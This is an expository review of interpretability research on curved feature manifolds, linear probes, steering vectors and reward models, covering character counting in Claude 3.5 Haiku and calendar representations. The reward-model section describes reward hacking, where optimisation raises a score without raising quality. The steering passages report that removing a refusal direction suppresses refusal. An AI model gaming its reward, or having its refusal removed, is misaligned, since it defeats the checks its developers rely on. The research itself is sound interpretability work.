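# Curved feature manifolds and the use of linear probes and steering vectors in reward models

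## What probes, steering vectors and reward models assume about activations

A large language model computes its output in layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). This list, often several thousand numbers long, is called the token's activation. Researchers look in these activations for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the day of the week a sentence mentions or the length of an answer. They usually assume that each feature lies along one straight direction in the space of activations, an assumption that goes back to work on word representations in 2013. Experiments since about 2024 have found that some features lie along curves and loops.

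If features often lie on curves in activation space, several standard tools rest on a linear approximation that may be poor. Researchers use linear probes to read features as weighted sums of activations, and steering vectors to change features by adding a fixed vector. Reward models, the scoring networks used to train chatbots, also end in a weighted sum. Nearly all the evidence of curvature comes from ordinary language models, so its implications for reward models are mostly inferred.

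### Reading an activation and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation h by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. This sum is written w·h + b, where w is the vector of weights. A researcher fits the weights on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and then uses the sum to estimate the sentiment of a new review.

A difference-of-means direction is v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it), so it needs no fitting. With French and English sentences, for example, v points from the English average to the French average. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + c·v, where the number c sets the strength. Adding the English-to-French vector should make the model continue in French.

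The same vector often serves as both a probe and a steering vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores how strongly a model expresses a trait by taking the dot product of the model's layer-20 activation and the trait's vector. It then adds a scaled copy of that vector at the same layer to test whether the model behaves differently, for example by sharing more money in a game where one player splits a sum.

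Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object. Suppose someone rewrites a network so that one coordinate of h is ten times larger and the next layer divides it by ten. The network's output is unchanged, but a steering vector now needs an entry ten times larger in that coordinate to give the same push, while a probe needs a weight ten times smaller to give the same reading. Because this change of units affects them in opposite ways, the two can't in general be the same thing.

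### The linear representation hypothesis, with one dimension per feature or several

Most papers take their statement of the hypothesis from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work done largely at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ, and the activation is a sum:

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

where xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. The ancestor of this idea is the 2013 finding that the vectors for words roughly satisfy king − man + woman = queen. The list of features can be longer than the list of coordinates, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. Its price is interference: when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

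*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) still treats an activation as a sum of features, but allows each feature to have more than one direction. It writes the activation as h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where fᵢ is a short list of numbers and Vᵢ places it in that feature's own small subspace, such as a plane. To avoid counting unrelated features as a single two-dimensional one, the definition requires that no rotation of the subspace splits the feature into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude would count as two features if they were independent.

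*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) expresses the same idea with a formula that separates how strongly a feature is present from the value it takes. Each feature contributes a strength multiplied by a unit vector inside its subspace. For colour, the strength would be how far colour is present in the text, and the unit vector would point to a particular hue. The formula reduces to one direction per feature if the unit vector never changes, but if the vector changes smoothly with the hue, its tip traces a curve.

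A curved feature contradicts the one-direction form of the hypothesis but is compatible with the subspace form. Much of the disagreement over whether the hypothesis is "false" depends on which form is meant. Chris Olah, who helped write the 2022 statement, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they add and scale as vectors do. He thought the second idea mattered much more, since most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. He also pointed out that any single fixed value of a feature still has its own direction. A probe that only needs to detect "Tuesday" can use the ray from the origin to Tuesday's point, whatever shape the seven days form together.

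### Curves, dimensions and distances

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. Here, it contains the activations for a feature's different values. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to locate a point on it, and its surrounding dimension is the dimension of the space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough to locate a point on it, but the surrounding space must have at least two dimensions.

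The distance between two points on a curve can be measured in a straight line or along the curve. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line and π, about 3.14, apart along the circle. For points ten degrees apart, the two distances agree to within about a tenth of a per cent. Short sections of a curve are nearly straight, which is one reason small edits to an activation can work well where large ones don't. The straight path between opposite points also passes through the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle and corresponds to no value of the feature.

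### Three claims that can each hold alone

People who call a feature "linear" may mean that it lies along one line, that a linear probe can read it, or that adding a direction changes it and nothing else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated these meanings and proved that they coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model outputs a word. Most probing and steering happens in middle layers, where the three properties need not coincide and counterexamples are easy to construct.

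A linear probe can read a feature perfectly even when the feature lies on a curve. For example, if a quantity z runs from 0 to 1 and each value is placed at the point (√(1 − z²), z), the points form a quarter of a circle, and a probe that reads only the second coordinate recovers z exactly. High probe accuracy is therefore no evidence that a feature is straight. This probe would fail on a full circle, where almost every reading corresponds to two different points. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the feature. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly learn to detect men.

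In the reverse case, three features lie in a plane, each along its own line, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active at a time, the activation's direction identifies the feature and its length gives the feature's strength. But no weighted sum of the activation's coordinates returns the strength of one feature and ignores the other two. The three unit vectors add up to zero, so weights that give zero on two of them must also give zero on the third.

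Real activations have far more than two dimensions, but the difficulty remains. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many dimensions a layer needs for m features when at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, results from 2006 show that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. If the decoder has to be a linear probe, they prove that the number must grow roughly with k². About k²·log m dimensions suffice in that case, so the total number of features can still be huge, but the linear probe limits how many can be active together.

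Steering also goes wrong in the turbine picture. Adding one unit along one blade gives the same point as subtracting one unit along each of the others, so later layers cannot distinguish the two changes. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a similar case, with three independent concepts represented in two dimensions, to argue that changing one must disturb the rest. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a feature has a clean direction, a vector computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may include whatever else differed between them.

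Steering can work cleanly even when the representation is curved or a probe cannot read the feature. In the quarter-circle example, if later layers use only the second coordinate, adding to that coordinate pushes the activation off the curve, but those layers respond as they would to a larger z. Similarly, at a token where the answer's language is not yet determined, a probe has nothing to read, but steering might still determine the language. Conversely, a probe can find information that the model never uses, and changing that information has no effect. Lee and colleagues treat whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it as separate questions. They want researchers who claim linearity to specify which question they are answering, and for which model, layer, feature and dataset.

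### The case for straight directions

The best general argument that features lie along straight lines comes from how networks compute. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, with simple non-linear steps in between. A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues reason that a non-linear code would take several layers to decode, which makes it a wasteful way to store anything the model needs often. But this argument supports reading by weighted sums more than it supports straight lines, because a weighted sum can also read a feature that lies along the quarter circle.

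There is also experimental evidence, much of it from 2023 and 2024. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a single direction, across a range of models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for refusal (declining a request). Adding the vector to activations induced refusal, and removing the part of each activation lying along it suppressed refusal. That same year Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge.

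How linear a feature looks can also depend on how the researcher defines it, so a feature that appears non-linear may just be the wrong one to probe for. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored only 62 to 75%, but probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

Later work has complicated the early results without overturning them. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a shared sentiment direction and looks for further structure that depends on how a word is used. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but removing a single direction built from a mixture of them still suppressed refusal broadly. In *Understanding Unreliability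 of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality and found that it worked more reliably when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed the same way. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line approximates the behaviour poorly.

For many behaviours that are either on or off, one direction seems to capture most of what matters in practice. This doesn't show that the underlying feature is straight, and most papers don't test whether it is. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and a substantial fraction of the work they classified assumes the hypothesis to justify a method.

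### Reward models

A reward model scores responses. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

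The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first response wins:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A response has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred if the two scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is large when the model misranks a pair and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

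To build the network, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token, and put a single linear layer in its place, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. This layer is the reward head:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the last layer's activation at the final token of the response. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. The constant b cancels in every comparison, and some papers leave it out.

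A reward head has the form of a linear probe for human preference. Fitting an ordinary probe leaves the activations unchanged, but training a reward model can also change the layers below the head, and so can rearrange the activations h to suit the head's weights w. We therefore can't infer from the head's linearity whether a feature such as length or politeness lies along a line or a curve in h. Only measurements inside reward models can settle that.

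Because the score is a linear function of the final activation, with weights w, adding a vector v to that activation changes the score by w·v for every response. A change at right angles to w leaves the score the same. This makes linear methods attractive for reward models. For example, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) computes difference-of-means directions inside reward models from pairs in which the model scored a flawed response above a good one.

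Developers use the reward model's score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise the score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged language model writes N responses, and developers keep the one with the highest score. In both cases the score is a stand-in for quality, and reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes the usual symptom, which is that the language model's score rises on the reward model used in training but falls on a more reliable one.

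Harder optimisation tends to make this worse. Each score is part quality and part error, so picking the highest of many scores favours large errors as well as high quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high as the number of candidates, N, grew. With a linear head, any feature that moves h along w raises the score, whether or not the people who supplied the preferences cared about it. Length is a familiar example.

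## Counting characters: a curved representation that a linear probe reads well

Old emails, source code and scanned court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. A language model trained on such text has to predict where the breaks fall, although its input is a sequence of token numbers that don't indicate how many characters each token has or where the margin is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

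One test passage wraps at 50 characters and describes the element with atomic number 13. It stops after the words "also called", 42 characters into a line. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the passage gives atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the difference between them and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

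The researchers took varied prose, removed every line break, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150. At every width, Haiku predicts the breaks with high probability by the third line. Each token has an exact label, the number of characters since the last break, which makes the count unusually easy to study.

### A probe score of 0.985 and a curve in six dimensions

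A linear probe fitted to the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, which means its predictions account for 98.5% of the variation in the count. Many researchers would report from this result alone that the model represents the count linearly.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 to get 150 points. They then ran a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The top six components together held 95% of the variance, whereas the first would hold all of it if the points lay on a line. The points form a twisting curve like a helix in the first three components, and the twist is more complicated in the next three.

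A second method, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, gave the same result. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Ten of the variant's ten million features tracked the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. About two were active at a time. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone traced almost the same curve, with slight kinks.

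As in the earlier quarter-circle example, a probe can read a curved feature perfectly. A simple helix, which is closer to Haiku's curve, also shows how little of the variance may lie along the line that the probe reads. Let z run from 0 to 1 and place each value at

(cos 2πz, sin 2πz, z)

This curve goes once around a circle of radius 1 while rising by 1. A probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers z exactly, so its R² is 1. But that coordinate accounts for less than 8% of the total variance, because its variance is 1/12 while the other two coordinates have a variance of 1/2 each. A high R² therefore does not limit how much the activations vary in other directions as the count changes.

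*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the same argument about vision models and adds that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout in the limit. A high probe score is therefore to be expected whether or not the geometry is straight. On three standard image datasets, how well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much of the variance lay along that property.

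A probe with a high R² can also make errors that matter for the task. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about five characters, the length of a short word. Gurnee and colleagues trained a second kind of probe, with separate weights for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was also five characters. They take this as a sign that the model's own estimate is noisy at that layer.

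They didn't find the mechanism by probing, either. They first tried one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress, partly because they probed for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They learned what to look for from the sparse features.

Researchers can still use linear probes on a curve by fitting many local ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) did this for a language model's estimate of the mean of a set of numbers, with one probe for each of several values between 300 and 700. The probes were accurate (0.99 at layer 15), but each one transferred only to nearby values. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, proposes replacing the single accuracy figure with four verdicts: whether a probe can read the quantity, what shape it has, whether its directions are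 its own or shared with other concepts, and whether the model uses it. Probes could read almost every quantity in that study, but the directions were heavily shared.

### Why the curve ripples

A model could give each of the 150 counts its own dimension. That would use many dimensions and place 42 as far from 43 as from 140, so even a small error in the count would produce an unrelated representation.

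The opposite extreme is a single dimension, with the counts spaced out along a ray. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, so with 150 counts the largest activation is far longer than the smallest. Transformers handle such a range badly. They also rescale activations to a standard length between steps, which removes most of the differences along a ray. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise that lets the activations for all counts have similar lengths, while keeping neighbouring counts close and distant counts well apart.

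Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, set on a circle to avoid endpoints. They want 150 unit vectors, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but they ask what happens when only five are available.

The similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart they are on the circle, so it can be written as a Fourier series, a sum of waves that go round the circle once, twice, three times and so on. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the largest terms and drops the rest. A constant term takes one dimension and each wave takes two (a cosine and a sine), so five dimensions have room for the constant, the wave that goes round once and the wave that goes round twice. If the desired similarity has a narrow peak, these terms have nearly equal weights. Treating them as exactly equal, the vector at angle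 θ is

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

and two vectors separated by an angle θ have similarity

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This similarity equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls to 0 at 72 degrees. The original similarity stays at 0 beyond that angle, but this one falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to 0 at 144 degrees and reaches 0.2 on the far side of the circle. Signal engineers call this overshooting "ringing". It appears in the curve as ripples, because the wave that goes round twice bends the circle out of its plane.

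Haiku's activations show the same alternation. The average activation for a given count is similar to those for neighbouring counts, opposed to those further away, and somewhat similar again to those further still. The probe weights and the directions of the ten sparse features also show this pattern. Fourier components capture at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity peaks get narrower and the alternation on either side of them gets stronger, as the toy problem predicts.

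The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve without any Fourier analysis built in, so packing many values into few dimensions is enough to produce ripples. Packing may not be what produced them in Haiku, though, and other theories attribute such curves to the statistics of the training text.

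### Removing the curve and moving along it

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the model uses the curve by deleting the count subspace, which is spanned by the top principal components of the 150 averages. At one early layer, they set the part of each activation in that subspace to zero and compared the result with deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the count subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

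They then changed the count without deleting it. In the aluminium passage, they replaced the activation h at the last token with

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average activation for the true count of 42 and μ_c is the average for some other count c. They made the edit at three adjacent early layers, and gave the previous token a count six characters lower so that the two would agree. Haiku's decision to break the line changed with c, and an edit confined to the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change it. This is one passage, so it is better evidence that the curve can control the decision than of how reliably it does so. The edit also swaps one point on the curve for another, so it avoids the region between them where a straight push might end up.

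Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the deletion in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 5, removing the top three principal components of the averages raised the typical line-breaking error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters for lines 150 characters wide. But removing a three-dimensional subspace built from probes, one for the count and two for its position on a circle, had little effect within the range of widths on which they had fitted the probes.

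A linear probe can read the count from either subspace. The likely explanation is that fitting a probe favours directions in which the count is easy to distinguish from everything else, and these needn't be the directions in which the activation moves most as the count changes. Removing the probe's directions would leave most of the curve in place. If behaviour doesn't change after a probe's direction is deleted, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores the feature.

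### The curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't check the original measurements directly. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same curve in seven open models, using 1,000 web documents with every line wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, it reports the layer where a linear probe reads the count best, the probe's R² at that layer, and the share of the variance in the averages that the top three principal components explain.

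| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve, as Haiku does. But their best layer is never among the first two, the probes do worse, and three components capture roughly as much as six do in Haiku. The data could explain some of these differences, since Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths and Sinii and Balagansky used only one. In the same layer of the same Llama model, Todd and colleagues got a probe R² of 0.86 and Sinii and Balagansky got 0.79, which gives an idea of how much the set-up matters.

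Gemma-3-4B is unusual because its averages lie almost entirely in three dimensions, yet a linear probe explains less than half of the variation in the count. Averaging removes the scatter of individual tokens around each point, but that scatter still affects the probe. So the averages can form a tidy curve even when a linear probe reads the count poorly, and a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the representation is a straight line.

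Even the largest version of GPT-2 predicts only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that exposure to formatted text in training matters more than model size.

They also fitted a turning rate to the curve and found one full turn about every 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, which is suspiciously close to their line length of 150 characters. PCA can produce wave patterns from smooth data that contains no waves (*From Neurons to Neutrons*, 2024), and a wave that completes one cycle over the sampled range could be such an artifact. Todd and colleagues also measured a turn of 155 characters on lines of up to 150, but when they extended the range to 300, the curve didn't go round a second time, and the fit of an ideal helix dropped from an R² of 0.69 to 0.18. The helix with a period of 155 is therefore probably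 a result of the experiment more than a property of the model. The deletion results still show that the model uses the subspace, and the ringing in Haiku appears in plain similarities, without PCA.

We also don't know how much the bend contributes. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to move its internal count towards an ideal shape, without training it on the correct line breaks. Using a helix as the target cut the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while using evenly spaced points on a straight line, read by the count probe, cut it to 8.4. So most of the gain came from making the count clearer, and the helix added a little more.

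The evidence for curved representations of other ordered quantities is mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three open models. For bracket depth and for table column, one component held over 90% of the variance of the averages. Bassi and Tomar count this as a replication of the curved manifold, but points with that much variance in one direction lie close to a straight line. In one model, depth 0 is also far from the other depths, while depths 2 to 10 nearly coincide. Indentation needed two or three components. The size of numbers needed four or five and formed no orderly curve, although a linear probe could partly read it, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new text.

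### Rotating one curve against another

To decide when to break a line, the model has to compare the current character count with the width of the line. In Haiku, the token for each line break represents the length of the line it ended, on a separate curve that resembles the one for the current count. Attention heads compare the two. An attention head controls how much information one token takes from each earlier token. It multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a "query" and the earlier token's activation by another to get a "key", and a large dot product between the query and key means strong attention.

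Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate the count curve against the width curve, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full, which makes the head attend strongly to the earlier line break. The same matrices work for every width. The toy circle shows how this is possible. A single linear map can turn (cos θ, sin θ) by some angle and (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) by twice that angle, which moves every point the same distance along the curve. Most rippled curves have no such map. If the counts and widths lay on a line, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and their product would keep growing with both instead of peaking where they match.

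One such head can't distinguish all the distances. The first one examined gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17 left. Haiku uses about three in the same layer, each with a different offset. Each head's output lies nearly along a line, but the sum of their outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances. Several layer-0 heads produce the curve for the count itself in a similar way, each writing nearly along a ray.

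This account led to a test that needed no access to the model's activations. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@", a marker used in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium passage drew the heads' attention away and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had been at 79%. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly pieces of code.

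The same arrangement appears in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the model nears the end of a sentence it was asked to write in a set number of words. When the model had to continue a list of equal-length random strings, the heads' keys lay on a curve of target lengths and their queries on a matching curve of current positions. Two of the heads aligned the curves closely, and the third aligned them with a skew. The similarities showed ringing, as they do in Haiku. Probes built from these heads also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

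### A straight boundary at the end

About nine-tenths of the way through its layers, Haiku compares the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of each quantity, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and each set is only moderately curved. The researchers suggest that less curvature is needed because the range is much smaller than 150.

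This arrangement makes it easy to decide whether to break the line. If the characters remaining, i, lie along one axis and the length of the next word, j, along another, the weighted sum j − i is positive exactly when the word doesn't fit. For "aluminum" it is 10 − 8 = 2, so the line should break. For "tin" with its space it is 4 − 8 = −4, so the word fits. The real averages aren't perfectly straight, but a flat boundary still separates the pairs where the line should break from the rest.

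On real text, a boundary computed from the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen place where a line should break scores higher than one where it shouldn't. Some of the error comes from using only three dimensions, and some from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The researchers also think the model must do something more for words that span several tokens, but they didn't work out what.

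So a model can store a quantity on a strongly curved manifold in its early layers and still arrange what it computes from that quantity so that one weighted sum gives the answer. This suggests that if response length lies on a curve in a reward model's middle layers, the curvature alone wouldn't prevent the reward head from reading length accurately.

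## Months and years: why training produces curved representations

Language models also form curved representations of calendar terms, which are far more common in text than fixed-width lines. In 2024 Engels and colleagues searched two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. Mistral had circles for days and months.

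The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component mostly tracked how strongly the feature was present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Mistral's activations for "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday on the circle than those for "very early on Monday", which suggests that the circle represents time as a continuous quantity.

A two-dimensional plot of a loop hides any bending in a third dimension. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of the days of the week and the months in three dimensions, both loops curved up and down along the third.

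### A table of which months appear together

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to the training text. It starts with word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words appear near each other. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

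To describe this, they use a table M with one row and one column per word. Its entry for words i and j is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

where P_ij is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words appear together as often as chance alone would produce, and positive if they do so more often.

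An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the list grows or shrinks. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training a word embedding approximately finds the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of every word's vector.

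For the twelve months, suppose that M_ij = C(j − i), where C depends only on the interval, counted round the year so that eleven months forward is the same as one month back. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To check this, take a wave that completes k cycles a year, with the value cos(30kj°) for month j, and multiply it by row i of the table:

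Σ C(d)·cos(30k(i + d)°) = cos(30ki°)·Σ C(d)·cos(30kd°) − sin(30ki°)·Σ C(d)·sin(30kd°)

Here each sum runs over the twelve intervals d. The last sum is zero, because C is the same for d months forward and d months back while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by its eigenvalue:

λ_k = Σ C(d)·cos(30kd°)

A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so most of the waves come in pairs.

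An invented example shows which waves come first. Let C be 1 for a month with itself, ½ for neighbouring months and 0 otherwise. Then λ_k = 1 + cos(30k°), which gives 1.87 for one cycle a year, 1.5 for two, 1 for three and 0 for six. Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because they give neighbouring months nearly the same value, as the table does. (The constant, k = 0, has the eigenvalue 2, but PCA subtracts the average and so removes it.)

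The leading pair therefore places month m at a point proportional to

(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

which is a circle with the months in order, 30 degrees apart. The next pair completes two cycles a year, so the third coordinate rises and falls twice on the way round. This bends the circle into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues call a calendar Pringle, after the crisp. The ripples in the character-counting curve have the same mathematics. In that toy problem the researchers chose how similar neighbouring points should be, whereas here the text determines it.

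Real months fit this closely but not perfectly. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) built the table from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The interval between months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in its entries. The first four eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for one cycle a year, and 0.88 and 0.76 for two cycles a year. Perfect symmetry would make each pair equal. If we average within each pair, the second circle has about two-thirds the radius of the first, so the curve bends substantially out of the plane.

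Most of the 19,115 occurrences of "may" were the verb, so Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 that looked like the month. The months' vectors then matched the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month labels.

This mathematics covers only word embeddings, but experiments have found the same shapes in large language models. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, and its activations had the predicted layout. When they gave it the month names alone, May was off the circle at every layer. With the longer prompt, this distortion faded in later layers.

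### Years, which do not wrap round

December is next to January, but 1999 is not next to 1900. The table for years is therefore not circulant, and the years at either end have neighbours on only one side. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for co-occurrence that falls off exponentially with the gap between two years, which is roughly what they found in Wikipedia. If x runs from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest, the coordinates alternate between

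sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x), cos(k₄x), …

apart from constants. The frequencies k₁, k₂ and so on no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range, and they depend on how quickly the co-occurrence falls off.

The first coordinate runs roughly from one end of the period to the other. The second is equal at the two ends and different in the middle, so together they trace a horseshoe. Each later coordinate adds a faster, smaller ripple. If the points lay on a straight line, the second coordinate would have no variance. But if co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over half the range, for example, the formulas give it a little over 40% of the variance of the first.

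We can learn little about the model from the period of a fitted helix, because the waves stretch to fit the range. This may be why the period researchers fitted to the line-breaking curve was so close to the line length.

The real curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years. In Gemma, the curve is also distorted because the model processes each digit as a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

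A linear probe can still recover the year by combining the waves to approximate a straight ramp, as a Fourier series does. Each extra wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for quantities spaced evenly around a loop, the best probe with N waves leaves at most about 0.61/N of the variation unexplained, or 6% with ten waves. In the Wikipedia embeddings for 1900 to 2020, the probe's error on the years used to fit it fell at about the predicted rate.

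### Blanking out the months

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle in the right order after information about how often they appear together is removed. They set every entry between two months in the co-occurrence table to the value expected by chance, then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Their abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but deleting whole sentences would also have changed the counts for other words. They also didn't retrain a language model, so the result is narrower than the abstract suggests.

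Their explanation is that the time of year is a hidden variable that affects many words. "Ski" appears more often with December, and "beach" with August. Suppose each such word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P_i·(1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is largest at zero. Averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i·P_j·(1 + K(t_i − t_j))

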